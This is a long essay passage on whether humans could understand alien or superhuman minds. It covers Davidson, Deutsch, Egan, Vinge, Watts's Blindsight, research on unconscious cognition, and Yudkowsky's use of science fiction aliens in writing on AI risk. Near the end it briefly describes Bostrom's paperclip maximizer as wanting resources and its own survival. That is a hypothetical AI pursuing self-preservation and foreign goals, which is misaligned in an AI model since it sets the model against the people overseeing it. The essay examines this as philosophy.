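Davidson also sets aside cases in which translation works in one direction only. *The Aliens Are Us* (Lichfield, Adams and Brooks 2016) describes such a case in China Miéville's novel *Embassytown* (2011). The novel's aliens, the Ariekei, each speak with two voices at once and can recognise a mind only in a single creature that does the same. Two people who pronounce the words perfectly mean nothing to them, and only human twins raised in identical conditions can make themselves understood. The humans have good grounds for calling the Ariekei's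 speech a language, but the Ariekei have none for calling English one. They would be wrong to conclude that English isn't a language, and we might make the same mistake about somebody else's speech. Davidson gives a good reason why we could never identify a wholly untranslatable language, but it is less clear that he has shown there couldn't be one.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson in 1986 that, just as people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand some truths that we can, there might be beings who understand truths that we never could. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this comparison only explains why the view opposed to Davidson's seems natural, and doesn't address Davidson's reasons. He offers a better example, in which a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. Both players use the board to explain how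 the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child still can't follow, and tests suggest that this child never will, except in very simple positions.

The child has every concept the explanation needs, including king, move and checkmate. So a person can be unable to understand a truth that their language can express. Even if we could translate everything an alien said, we might, like the child, fail to understand it.

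### From universal computers to universal understanding

Greg Egan compares minds to computers in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). A computer that can do a few basic operations can run any calculation that any other computer can. Egan's 1988 Amiga could therefore in principle do whatever his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he were willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds, and that humans have already crossed the threshold. Beings a billion years older than us might think faster or know more, but he thinks that "given enough patience, and a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us.

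The British physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. He told Nautilus that "people" includes any beings elsewhere in the universe who can create explanations. In a passage reprinted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper always have. If we lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then in his view Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world is inexplicable, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

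Both views build on this universality of computers. Deutsch said on the Naval podcast that even aliens could only have faster computers with more memory. If an alien's brain follows physical laws that a computer can simulate, a universal machine could reproduce everything the brain does. A person can act as a universal machine by following its rules on paper, so with unlimited time and paper, a person could work through every step of an alien's thinking.

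Someone who simulated an alien on paper wouldn't necessarily understand what the alien was thinking. They would be much like the man imagined by the philosopher John Searle, who sits in a room and follows written rules for producing replies in Chinese. His replies could be perfect although he knows no Chinese.

Working through an alien's thoughts by hand would also take an enormous amount of time. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, but if an alien brain performed a thousand trillion simple operations a second, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thought. A computer could do this faster, but the person would then only be watching the computer do the work.

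Universality alone also doesn't amount to understanding, because some very simple systems have it. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, holds that swirling patterns on a lifeless planet can be computationally as sophisticated as anything on Earth, and he is willing to call them intelligent. Readers who don't think that a storm understands anything will think understanding requires something more. In Egan's own story, the carpets are universal computers, but a carpet doesn't understand the squid inside it.

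Minsky suggests that the ingredient might be people's ability to treat a whole description as a single part of another description. We can hold only a few things in mind at once, but one of them can be "the banking system", which stands for thousands of facts that we can look up when we need them. This lets a small working memory deal with structures of any size. Dogs and storms don't seem to have this ability, so it is a plausible mechanism for Egan's threshold.

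The method works only if the subject divides into parts we can study more or less separately. The proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, divides badly. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accept the result, but many have complained that the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Nobody knows whether an alien's most important ideas would divide into pieces small enough for us to understand. Minsky's argument about whole scenes is a reason to expect that they would, because a mind that couldn't divide its problems would learn very slowly. But pieces small enough for an alien could still be too big for us.

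Deutsch allows only two reasons for failing to understand something, a lack of memory or an inexplicable world, and Edward's example fits neither. The checkmate has an explanation that the two players know, and nothing supernatural prevents the child from following it. A notebook wouldn't help the child much, because the child has to see how the moves fit together. Deutsch might answer that the child could learn, as most children do, but his argument would then depend on adults being able to go on learning without limit, which he doesn't prove. He also describes his claim that each artificial mind would be a general-purpose explainer as a guess.

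The human mind could also be changed. Paolo borrows a program that lets him see in sixteen dimensions, and if we may do the same, it is much more likely that we could understand anything. But a chimpanzee might also understand quantum theory if we rebuilt its brain, and on Edward's reading, Nagel would no longer count a person changed this way as one of us.

### Alien science

Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher whose essay appeared in the same 1985 collection as Minsky's, argued that aliens could be excellent scientists and still have a science quite unlike ours. We all live in one universe with one set of laws, but science also depends on the questions its practitioners ask, and those depend on their senses, needs and surroundings. Beings under permanent cloud would have little reason to develop astronomy. Rescher thought that alien science could differ from ours in its mathematics,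 subjects and concepts, and that we might not recognise some of it as science.

This is a convincing account of why alien science would be different, but such differences need not be permanent. Benford calls Aristotle an alien in a limited sense, because he had no concept of quanta and so could have held no opinion about quantum electrodynamics. Every physics student also starts life without that concept and acquires it in about twenty years. The historian Thomas Kuhn said that scientists before and after a revolution live in different worlds, and Davidson remarks that Kuhn described the old worlds brilliantly in modern language.

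In Lem's *His Master's Voice*, Hogarth mocks "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that we are ready to understand anything that reaches us from space. He compares his colleagues to a savage who warms himself at a fire of burning books and thinks he has found out what books are for. Simons agrees that cognitive universality is a myth, because nobody starts with the right concepts, or even the right questions. He thinks scientists can sometimes construct them, though never with a guarantee of success. Deutsch would accept most of this, since he believes people create new explanations by trial and error, but he and Simons disagree about whether the attempt can always succeed. The history of science can't settle the disagreement, because it mostly records the problems that people managed to solve.

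### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that people would soon build greater-than-human minds that they could not understand. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) says he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argues that such minds could design still better ones, and that change would become so fast that all our models of the future would fail. Writers who tried to extrapolate carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable beings millions of years ahead, and now expected them within decades.

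Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, as the cheela's minds do. A strongly superhuman mind is better in kind, though he admits it is hard to say how. He asks whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

Egan could agree about the dog, because it is below his threshold. He and Vinge disagree about whether there are further thresholds above us. Vinge acknowledges that he has only analogies to support the idea. On Egan's side, computers show that a single threshold can be enough, since no machine, however advanced, can compute more than a universal one. But Egan's comparison assumes that understanding works like computation in this respect.

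Vinge's claim is also mainly about prediction. Nobody in 1850 foresaw the theory of relativity, but a physicist of the time could have learned it from a good textbook. Similarly, we might fail to foresee what a superhuman mind would do and still understand it afterwards, if it explained its actions and gave us enough time. Partial prediction is possible even without understanding, as when rats learn where people leave rubbish without knowing anything about human plans.

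Even if we can understand any general intelligence in principle, that might not help us much. According to a reader's summary of Egan's position in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, an online discussion, faster machines would still crush us in practice, and we would be their equals only if somebody slowed them down.

### Understanding a goal without sharing it

An alien could explain itself to us completely and still want something we would never want. One sentence is enough to explain the goal of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, but understanding that goal gives nobody a reason to help make paperclips. Deutsch is more hopeful because he thinks moral questions have objective answers that people can discover, as they do in physics, though a being that discovered those answers might not care about them.

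Davidson later argued that interpreters must assume that speakers share some of their basic values, as well as most of their ordinary beliefs. If so, we could hardly attribute any wants to a creature that had none of ours. The paperclip maximizer does share some of our wants, since it wants metal, energy and its own survival, and we could recognise those wants long before we learned what they were for.

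Lichfield and colleagues discuss a story told partly from the viewpoint of aliens whose values are so unlike ours that neither side could judge the other's. Lichfield compares it to telling the same story in words and in musical notation, and wonders whether anyone would want to read it. He also mentions the Presger, an alien species in the series of novels Ann Leckie began with *Ancillary Justice* (2013). Humans can't tell whether the Presger have motives in any human sense, but the two sides have signed a treaty and stopped fighting. A treaty requires each side to predict only a little of what the other will do, and two species that understood each other perfectly could still go to war over a planet they both wanted.

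## Watts's Blindsight and intelligence without consciousness, 2006

The alien in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) speaks fluent English from the start but doesn't understand what it is saying, so people can't reach an agreement with it. Watts, a Canadian trained as a marine biologist, wanted to imagine minds that outthink people but have no conscious experience. The flies in Lem's *The Invincible* have no conscious experience either, but unlike Watts's aliens, they can't plan or predict.

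The story begins in 2082, after thousands of alien probes have photographed the Earth and burned up in its atmosphere. A ship called Theseus goes to look for whoever sent them. Its linguist, Susan James, has divided her brain among four personalities, who take turns to speak. Isaac Szpindel is the biologist and Amanda Bates the soldier. The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire. Vampires were an extinct human subspecies that ate people, and geneticists revived them because they are good at spotting patterns. Siri Keeton, the narrator, lost half his brain to surgery as a child. His job is to explain the others' work to people on Earth by reading their behaviour, without understanding the work itself.

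### The voice from Rorschach

Half a light year from home, the crew find an object hidden in orbit around a dark body ten times as massive as Jupiter. It is a tangle of loops and spines nearly thirty kilometres across, and it is still growing. It greets Theseus by name and calls itself Rorschach. It has apparently learned English by listening to several years of radio traffic between human ships. James is impressed at first because it can nest clauses at least four levels deep, and she tells the others that it isn't a parrot.

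In four hours of conversation, Rorschach offers little except warnings to stay away. It mentions dangerous religious observances and dangers in low orbit. When James asks which it means, it answers, "The environment of the disturbances." She wonders whether it handles language in smaller units than humans do, which would let it answer quickly but make it lose track of what a whole statement means.

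Sascha, another of James's personalities, then tries some trick sentences on Rorschach, including "our cousins lie about the family tree" and "we do not like annoying cousins". The cousins might be telling lies about the tree or lying down around it, and she might dislike cousins who annoy her or dislike annoying her cousins. Rorschach only says that it would like to know about the tree. She invents a word, "Hobblinites", and it doesn't ask what the word means. Finally she insults it obscenely, but it is as friendly as ever the next time it calls.

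James decides that Rorschach has learned which words usually follow which but doesn't understand what they mean. She says it could still be intelligent, but the crew aren't really talking to it.

Her evidence is suggestive, but people often let ambiguities pass because context usually makes one meaning obvious. The insult shows very little, since an alien could understand every word and not be offended. The invented word is a better test because a listener who understood the rest of the sentence would notice it, although one with something to hide might not say so.

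### Searle's Chinese room

Szpindel compares Rorschach to the Chinese room in Searle's 1980 thought experiment. In the experiment, a man who doesn't know Chinese matches the shapes on each slip of paper to shapes in a huge book and copies out the answer the book gives, so the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* says that Watts based his main hypothesis on this argument, and that Searle meant to refute the idea that a computer able to do everything a human can would also be conscious. Searle made the slightly narrower claim that running a program is not enough, by itself, to make a machine understand anything. He accepted that machines can understand, because he thought the brain was a machine.

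Siri explains the argument to his girlfriend and calls it a fallacy. He says the whole room understands Chinese although the man, who is only one component, does not, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle had already answered that the man could memorise the rules and work in the open air. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. A critic can reply that a second mind, which does know Chinese, would then be using the man's brain. James's four personalities share a brain in much the same way, though the idea sounds far-fetched.

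Rorschach differs from Searle's room in two ways. First, the room's answers are by definition as good as a native speaker's, so it would have handled Sascha's trick sentences. Rorschach's mistakes are the only way James can tell that it doesn't understand. Second, the man in the room has only slips of paper, whereas Rorschach steers rocks through complicated orbits and can see the ship it is talking to. It might understand "rock" quite well but not understand "cousin" at all. In *Peter Watts*, an interview by John Knych, Watts says he had the Chinese room in mind when he wrote these scenes and wasn't thinking of language models.

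Siri admits that he is a sort of Chinese room himself. He can predict people's behavior from their posture and tone of voice, but when his dying girlfriend calls to say goodbye, he searches records of other people's last words for something to say and never answers her.

### The scramblers

The crew break into Rorschach several times. Its magnetic fields make them hallucinate, and sometimes leave them blind but able to sense where to reach. They kill one of the creatures inside, which they call scramblers, and later capture two more. A scrambler has a round body and long, jointed arms, and is more than two metres across. In *Notes and References*, an essay printed with the novel, Watts concedes that a scrambler looks a lot like a brittle star, a relative of the starfish. He also credits jellyfish for the way scramblers grow in stacks and bud off.

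The scramblers have no genes and no brain, and Rorschach's magnetic fields control much of their chemistry. The nerves that move a scrambler's arms also do its thinking when the arms are idle. Robert Cunningham, who becomes the biologist after Szpindel dies, suspects that the scramblers inside Rorschach are all linked into one network, which would make them a group mind.

One young scrambler had stayed unseen in front of the crew. Human eyes jump several times a second, and the brain ignores the blur during each jump. The scrambler detected the electrical activity of the watchers' nerves and moved only while their eyes were jumping. The trick failed when several people were watching, because their eyes didn't jump at the same time. Cunningham finds the trick frightening because scramblers had never met human eyes before, so they can't have evolved it, and this one must have worked it out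 on the spot.

James overhears the captive scramblers tapping to each other through the wall between their cages. One half-second exchange lasts almost a minute when she slows it down. She can't decode it, so she turns to a method she hates. She shows one scrambler a shape and gives the other a menu of shapes, then fills both cages with painful microwaves until the second picks the shape the first saw. They can stop the pain only by passing the information on.

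The scramblers start with yellow squares. Six and a half minutes later they can tell apart moving solids that differ by one facet in a single frame. Ten minutes after James tells them that one plus one is two, they are predicting ten-digit prime numbers. She says they are smarter than people, and is horrified at what she is doing to them. Cunningham replies that millions of computer programs do sums "without ever waking up". James never learns the scramblers' language, although she knows exactly what information each message contains.

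The scramblers easily meet Campbell's challenge to invent a creature that thinks as well as a man, or better, but not like one. Two further episodes persuade most of the crew that the scramblers aren't conscious. In the first, James teaches one a simple sign language and asks it to name the objects on a screen: a pyramid, a star, Rorschach and a scrambler. It leaves out the scrambler, but answers correctly once the microwaves come on. Siri later decides that it took her to be asking what it was aware of, and that it wasn't aware of itself.

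This is a lot to conclude from a single mistake by a dying animal. A creature aware of nothing should also have left out the pyramid and the star, so the mistake suggests at most that the scrambler was not aware of itself.

In the second episode, Sarasti makes the captives solve an old set of puzzles while he floods their cages with oxygen, which is poisonous to them, and they do as well as before. Then he stabs Siri through the hand and chases him round the ship, telling him that pain has made him miss every other threat. The comparison isn't fair, because a person breathing an odorless poison such as carbon monoxide might also go on solving puzzles for a while without noticing anything wrong.

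### Why small talk could be an attack

Sascha asks Siri to imagine how a scrambler would react to human broadcasts. The scrambler has senses, plans and technology, but it does not observe its own thinking. The broadcasts are too orderly to have arisen by chance, so something intelligent must have sent them. Signals from relatives, allies or enemies can be worth decoding, but these are full of people describing how they feel, what they enjoyed and who they think they are. Such statements contain nothing the scrambler could use, and decoding them takes time and energy.

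The scrambler concludes that somebody has disguised nonsense as information to waste its resources. It treats the signal from Earth as a virus, because in biology something that uses up its host's resources and gives nothing back is a parasite. Nobody on Earth meant any harm, but the scramblers think that humans attacked first.

Sarasti's theory that scramblers treat human signals as an attack is ingenious, but it has them overlook the obvious possibility that the signals weren't meant for them. A fox hears birdsong all day, most of it useless to the fox, and doesn't have to treat it as an attack. Watts also says in his notes that a creature could track other creatures' intentions without being aware of its own. If so, scramblers should be able to work out that humans talk to one another about their feelings and that this affects what they do. The theory requires aliens who immediately understand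 human eye movements to miss the purpose of gossip. James never quite accepts the theory.

### Where the idea came from

Watts told Knych that the novel began with a collection of natural history essays, edited by the biologist Richard Dawkins, that he read when he was about thirty. In an afterword, Dawkins listed the great unsolved mysteries of biology. One of the first was consciousness, since it is easy to imagine a "meat robot" that does everything we do without being aware of any of it. Watts was embarrassed that he had never wondered about this, and he thought about it for some fifteen years before writing the novel.

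Watts hadn't planned to argue that consciousness is useless. According to Mirina's thesis on the novel, *Anthropocentrism and Consciousness in Science Fiction* (2024), he said in a 2018 talk that he had set out to propose a new function for it. But he found that unconscious systems could also perform every function he considered, such as learning, language or strategy. As his deadline approached, he still hadn't found a function unique to consciousness, so he wrote the story about consciousness having none.

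The novel ends with well over a hundred references to scientific papers and books. Watts told Knych that they protect him from nitpickers but don't prove he is right. He said there are so many theories of consciousness that a novelist can find a respectable paper to support almost any of them. The references let the author say "suppose this was the truth" and then work out the consequences. In his notes he calls the book a thought experiment and hopes that people who think the benefits of consciousness outweigh its drawbacks are right.

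Readers have often taken the idea more seriously. Mirina reports that Watts expected neuroscientists to tear it apart, and that university courses began using the novel as a textbook. The reviewer in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade* (2011) calls it the best hard science fiction novel of its decade, but is not convinced by all the conclusions drawn from its central argument.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

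1. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems.
2. Problems can be solved without consciousness.
3. Consciousness costs time and energy.
4. Natural selection may therefore favour intelligent creatures without consciousness, and discard it where it has appeared.

The first step is a definition, close to Bostrom's. The second is a stronger claim than it first seems, because selection would discard consciousness only if unconscious creatures could solve all the problems that matter for survival at least as well as conscious ones. The fourth is only a claim about what may be true. Sarasti goes further and thinks unconscious intelligence is normal throughout the universe and humans are a fluke.

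Watts argues that the fact that humans are still conscious doesn't prove that consciousness is an advantage, because selection is slow. Dodos, for example, survived without flight until sailors arrived.

When someone suggests a use for consciousness, Watts asks whether he can imagine an unconscious system doing the same job, and so far he always can. Imagining such a system doesn't show that consciousness is useless. We can imagine a fish that swims by squirting water instead of using its tail, but a trout's tail is still useful to the trout. The second step depends on what actual brains can do without consciousness.

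### Seeing without knowing it

The title refers to a real condition in which people fully or partly blinded by damage to the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can still respond to things they don't consciously see. In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a patient known as D.B., who had lost vision on his left side after surgery. He said he saw nothing there. But when they made him guess, he could point to where a light had been and tell an X from an O much more often than chance would allow, and he was astonished to hear how well he had done. A doctor blinded by two strokes, whom Beatrice de Gelder's team studied in 2008, walked down a corridor full of boxes and chairs without touching them, although he didn't know they were there.

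Some researchers doubt that blindsight patients see nothing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they have poor conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. Similarly, someone asked whether they saw a faint star may cautiously say no, but if made to guess whether it was left or right of a tree, they may well be correct. Some patients do say that they sense something, such as a dark movement.

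One way round the problem is to ask patients to bet on their answers. In 2007, Navindra Persaud and his colleagues showed a pattern in the blind area of a patient known as G.Y. during one of two time intervals, then asked him which interval it was. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After each answer he could bet a small or a large sum on it. He bet the large sum on only about half of his correct answers, so he won less than he could have, as if he did not know when he was right. This looks like good evidence of unconscious sight, although cautious people also bet too little on things they half see. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips that caution explains some of the experiments but not all, because some patients' awareness is clearly worse than their ability to tell things apart.

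Even if blindsight is fully unconscious, it is weak support for the idea of intelligent, unconscious aliens like the scramblers. The patients see worse than other people, and they rarely use what they see unless someone makes them guess. This doesn't prove that consciousness improves vision, since the injury also destroyed much of the machinery for seeing. But the patients are evidence only that unconscious vision can do some of what conscious vision does.

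### Libet's clock

In a speech near the end of the novel, an unidentified voice tells Siri that his body begins to act half a second before he decides to move. The claim comes from experiments that the physiologist Benjamin Libet published in 1983. Volunteers watched a spot that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity before each movement. Libet averaged the recordings over 40 movements at a time because the build-up before a single movement was too faint to see.

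The build-up of brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the volunteers felt the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before it, roughly a third of a second after the build-up began. The speech exaggerates this. The half second is the time from the start of the build-up to the movement, not to the decision, and Libet found the early activity in the brain, not in the arm. He also thought the conscious mind still had time to stop the movement.

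Aaron Schurger and two colleagues offered a different explanation in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no other prompt to move may do so when the drift crosses a threshold. Recordings lined up by the moment of movement will therefore always show a rise beforehand, just as river records always show the water rising before a flood. On this account, the rise isn't evidence of an earlier decision. To test their explanation, they interrupted people at random with a click and asked them to move at once. The quickest responses tended to come when activity had already drifted upwards before the click, and people can't have been preparing to respond to a click they didn't expect. If Schurger is right, the decision may happen about when people say it does.

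Watts told Knych that decisions happen 7 to 10 seconds before we become aware of them. This figure matches a 2008 brain-scanning study by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, in which 14 people chose to press a left or a right button. Patterns of activity several seconds earlier predicted the choice about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That shows a slight bias towards one button, which is far from a decision. Watts is more careful about Libet in his notes, where he adds "but see" and cites two other papers.

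Both experiments also involved choices that didn't matter, with no reason to prefer one option, so they tell us little about a person who spends a week comparing two job offers.

### Sleepwalkers and hidden sums

Watts gives sleepwalking as another example. He told Knych about a man in Toronto who drove across the city in his sleep, stabbed his mother-in-law to death, cleaned up, went home and got caught. He must mean Kenneth Parks, who in 1987 drove about 23 kilometres, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured her husband. Parks in fact went straight to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict in 1992.

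If Parks was asleep, a person can drive and commit violence without ordinary waking consciousness. But he knew the road, and sleepwalkers are usually bad at anything new. They may also have some conscious experience during an episode. In 2009 Delphine Oudiette and her colleagues interviewed 43 adults who had sleepwalking or sleep terrors, and about 70 per cent remembered at least one dream-like scene that went with an episode.

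As the novel was going to press, Watts read what he called "very timely experimental support". The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had asked people to choose the best of four imaginary cars, each described by twelve facts. Some people thought about the cars for four minutes before choosing, and others did word puzzles first. About 60 per cent of the distracted group picked the best car, but only about a quarter of those who had thought about the choice did, which is no better than guessing. This seemed to show that the unconscious mind is better at complicated decisions. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues repeated the test with 399 people and found no advantage for the distracted group. They also found that the positive results had mostly come from small studies.

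In other experiments, researchers flash a problem too faintly, or in too much clutter, for people to notice it. In 2012 Asael Sklar and his colleagues showed one eye a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 while bright patterns flashed in the other eye, so that volunteers saw only the patterns. The volunteers then read a number aloud, and were slightly quicker if it was the answer. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann later reanalysed the data and found the evidence much weaker. Researchers using this method commonly test afterwards who could see the hidden sum, and keep only people who scored no better than chance. But some of those people did see a little and were unlucky on the test, so some conscious seeing still affects the results.

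Liad Mudrik and Leon Deouell reviewed brain recordings from studies like these in 2022. They found some evidence that people can process the category of an unseen object or the meaning of an unseen word, but no solid evidence that people can combine unseen words into a sentence or the parts of an unseen scene into a whole. If this is right, human brains do much less without consciousness than the novel suggests. Better evidence for the second step comes from machines. A chess program beats every human player, and few people think it feels anything. But its designers built it for chess, while an animal has to cope with many different situations.

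### What consciousness costs

The third step also has mixed support. Watts is right that attention to one's own movements can impair performance. The psychologist Sian Beilock and her colleagues found that experienced golfers putted worse when they concentrated on their swing. Beginners putted better when they did the same. This fits the view of Siri's unidentified speaker, who calls consciousness "training wheels", but it also suggests that consciousness is useful to anyone still learning.

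The amount of energy consciousness uses is harder to establish. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and in deep sleep, when people usually report little or no experience, its sugar use falls by about 40 per cent. But a sleeping brain also stops doing most of the other things a waking brain does, and nobody has measured the energy consciousness uses on its own. Watts cites an experiment in which fruit flies bred to learn well lost out to ordinary flies when food was short. He admits that this concerns the demands of intelligence, and so it counts against clever aliens as much as against conscious ones.

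A deeper difficulty is that the second and third steps are hard to combine. Dawkins's meat robot behaves exactly as we do. If somebody stabbed it in the hand, it would scream, run away and miss other dangers, and it would be no faster than we are. Removing only consciousness from a person would therefore gain nothing. Scramblers have a different design and behave differently, so what makes them superior may be their faster nerves and better arithmetic. Watts compares consciousness to a tapeworm, but a tapeworm does harm because it does something. If consciousness does nothing, it can't slow anyone down, and if it does slow us down, it has effects, some of which might be useful.

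### Learning something new

Some researchers think that flexible learning is one of those useful effects. In an experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, published in 1998, people heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye, and many of them learned to blink at the tone. If the tone was still sounding when the puff came, people learned this whether or not they had noticed the connection. If a silence of half a second or a second separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned to blink. The result suggests that people need awareness to link events separated in time, though later studies don't all agree. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka go further and argue that an animal is probably conscious if it can learn almost any new combination of sights, sounds and actions, and build on what it has learned.

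The novel anticipates this objection. The voice that lectures Siri says that even if people learn consciously, there may be other ways to learn, and points to software that improves with experience. Saberhagen's bead boxes, which improved at checkers, are a simple example, so the reply is reasonable. But it shows only that aliens might learn without consciousness, not that our ancestors could have lost consciousness and still learned as well, and selection can act only on animals that exist.

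Functionalists have a stronger objection. If consciousness is just the process of making information available to the whole brain for planning, memory and speech, evolution can't remove it and leave the planning in place. On this view the scramblers are conscious, however odd their experiences may be. But Mirina notes that the philosopher of mind David Rosenthal argued, a year after the novel appeared, that consciousness has no significant function. Watts told Knych that functionalist theories describe computation without explaining why it should feel like anything. He may be right, but if nobody can explain what makes a brain conscious, it is hard to be sure that a scrambler isn't.

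### A self and a feeling

Watts and his characters often treat consciousness and self-awareness as the same thing. Mirina summarises a useful distinction by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who separates how awake a creature is, what it experiences, and its experience of being a self. Seth also divides the experience of being a self, separating, for example, a person's sense of their own body from their sense of their life story.

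A creature could lack a life story and still feel pain. Newborn babies probably feel pain this way, and some people who take psychedelic drugs say that their sense of self disappeared while colours and sounds became more vivid. Watts cites studies in which orangutans consistently recognised themselves in mirrors, chimpanzees did so about half the time, and gorillas not at all. He tentatively suggests that gorillas may have lost sentience as they evolved. But a gorilla that doesn't recognise its reflection still cries out when hurt, and most people would suppose that it feels pain.

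The novel's best evidence, the missing scrambler on the screen, concerns only the self. So does most of what Watts says about the drawbacks of consciousness, since art, brooding and talk about feelings depend on reflection. It is much more plausible that selection might sometimes discard the habit of thinking about oneself than that it would discard all experience. Watts's dodo reply also works better for the claim about self-reflection. If only a few apes are self-aware, the trait is recent, and selection may not have had time to remove it. But if fish and birds have experiences, as many biologists now suspect, then experience has probably lasted for hundreds of millions of years, which is a long time for a useless and wasteful trait to survive.

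The difference would matter a great deal to James, because if the scramblers lack only a self and can still feel pain, she tortured them. When the microwaves come on, the scramblers drag themselves round their cages and then stop moving, and patterns race across their skins. Siri thinks at the time that they are probably screaming. Later he accepts Sarasti's view that nobody can torture a creature that isn't sentient.

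## How writers on AI risk used science fiction's aliens, 2007 to 2025

A few weeks before *Blindsight* came out in October 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky finished a draft chapter on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In it he complained that people can't help imagining other minds as human, and took one of his main examples from the covers of old science fiction magazines. Writers and critics of science fiction had been making the same complaint for decades.

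### Aliens who are always men

The American anthropologist Loren Eiseley wrote in *Little Men and Flying Saucers*, an essay in his book *The Immense Journey* (1957), that he had read about bird men, lizard men and tree men, and each time found an ordinary man in "an ill-fitting coat of feathers", who was still attracted to the pretty girl getting out of the spaceship.

Eiseley's objection rests on Darwin's theory. Many naturalists before 1859 thought that God had planned the animals as steps towards man, and some concluded that he must have made men on other planets too. Under natural selection there is no such plan. Species change through accidents and local conditions, so the history of life on each world is unique, and Eiseley thought that even the same environment would hardly ever produce the same complex creature twice. Evolution does sometimes repeat a single solution, as when octopuses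 and our ancestors separately evolved camera-like eyes because light works the same way for both. Some human motives might therefore evolve elsewhere, but a whole human mind in an alien body is very unlikely.

According to Malmgren's *Self and Other in SF* (1993), Lem accused American science fiction writers in particular of reducing every meeting with aliens to ruling them or being ruled by them, and so projecting their own fears onto the universe. Lem's *Cosmology and Science Fiction* (1977) adds that faster-than-light travel and time travel have made the genre's cosmos small and cosy. Most of its civilisations resemble forecasts of the Earth in 2000 or 2300, with nineteenth-century colonial politics. Even the bloodshed is a "humanized cruelty", he argues, because readers understand conquest, whereas the real universe is indifferent to them. He made an exception for Olaf Stapledon, the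 author of *Star Maker*, who had worked alone and could still see the universe that astronomers describe.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, whom Malmgren quotes, divides fictional aliens into two sorts. Anthropocentric aliens exaggerate human traits and serve as mirrors for us. Unknowable aliens have an "essential strangeness", though Benford admits that nobody can depict something totally alien. His example is a Terry Carr story in which the aliens insist that "two and two are orange", which Davidson would probably have treated as a mistranslation.

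Malmgren explains the division by how authors work. Some extend a trait that people have, and others leap to something new, which they can show only through effects that nobody in the story can explain, as Lem does with his ocean. The aliens in Orson Scott Card's Ender novels, which began in 1985, belong to the first group. Card grades strangers by how foreign they are. A *raman* is a non-human with whom people can reach agreement, and a *varelse* is one with whom conversation is impossible. His pequeninos, who look like small pigs, cut open two human scientists to honour them, because pequeninos who die this way grow into trees. They are horrified to learn that humans don't. Malmgren complains that the pequeninos "talk like hard-headed midwesterners".

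Card's scale has no clear place for a being that can talk with us but wants something we could never accept. A Berserker, for example, bargains with people only when doing so helps it kill more of them. Writers on AI risk worry mostly about minds like this.

The dispute about fictional aliens continues in *Aldiss's Error* (Vector, 2026), which criticises the British novelist Brian Aldiss for objecting to any aliens in fiction even though he had written several himself.

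### The monster and the torn dress

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* appeared in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Hibbard's reply to him (2006) shows that Yudkowsky had sent a version to mailing lists in June 2006, describing it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, his term for AI with benevolent goals.

In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) describes the artist's mistake on the bug-eyed monster covers as the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term for treating something in one's own mind as a property of the world. For example, someone who hasn't looked at a tossed coin may say it has a fifty per cent chance of being heads, but the fifty per cent describes the person's ignorance, not the coin.

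Yudkowsky then imagines the artist defending the picture by saying that the insect may start out liking hard shells, but once it meets human women it will realise that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to prefer it. Yudkowsky answers that an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like anything else. Similarly, a man who loves his wife wouldn't take a pill to love a stranger instead, even if the stranger were easier to live with. People make the artist's argument about AI when they say that a clever enough machine would notice its goal was silly and pick a better one.

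The covers are weak evidence of what the artists believed about aliens. They were meant to sell magazines, largely to young men, and the woman was there to attract those buyers. In his blog essay *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky remarks that the monsters never go after men in torn shirts, which fits this explanation at least as well as his own.

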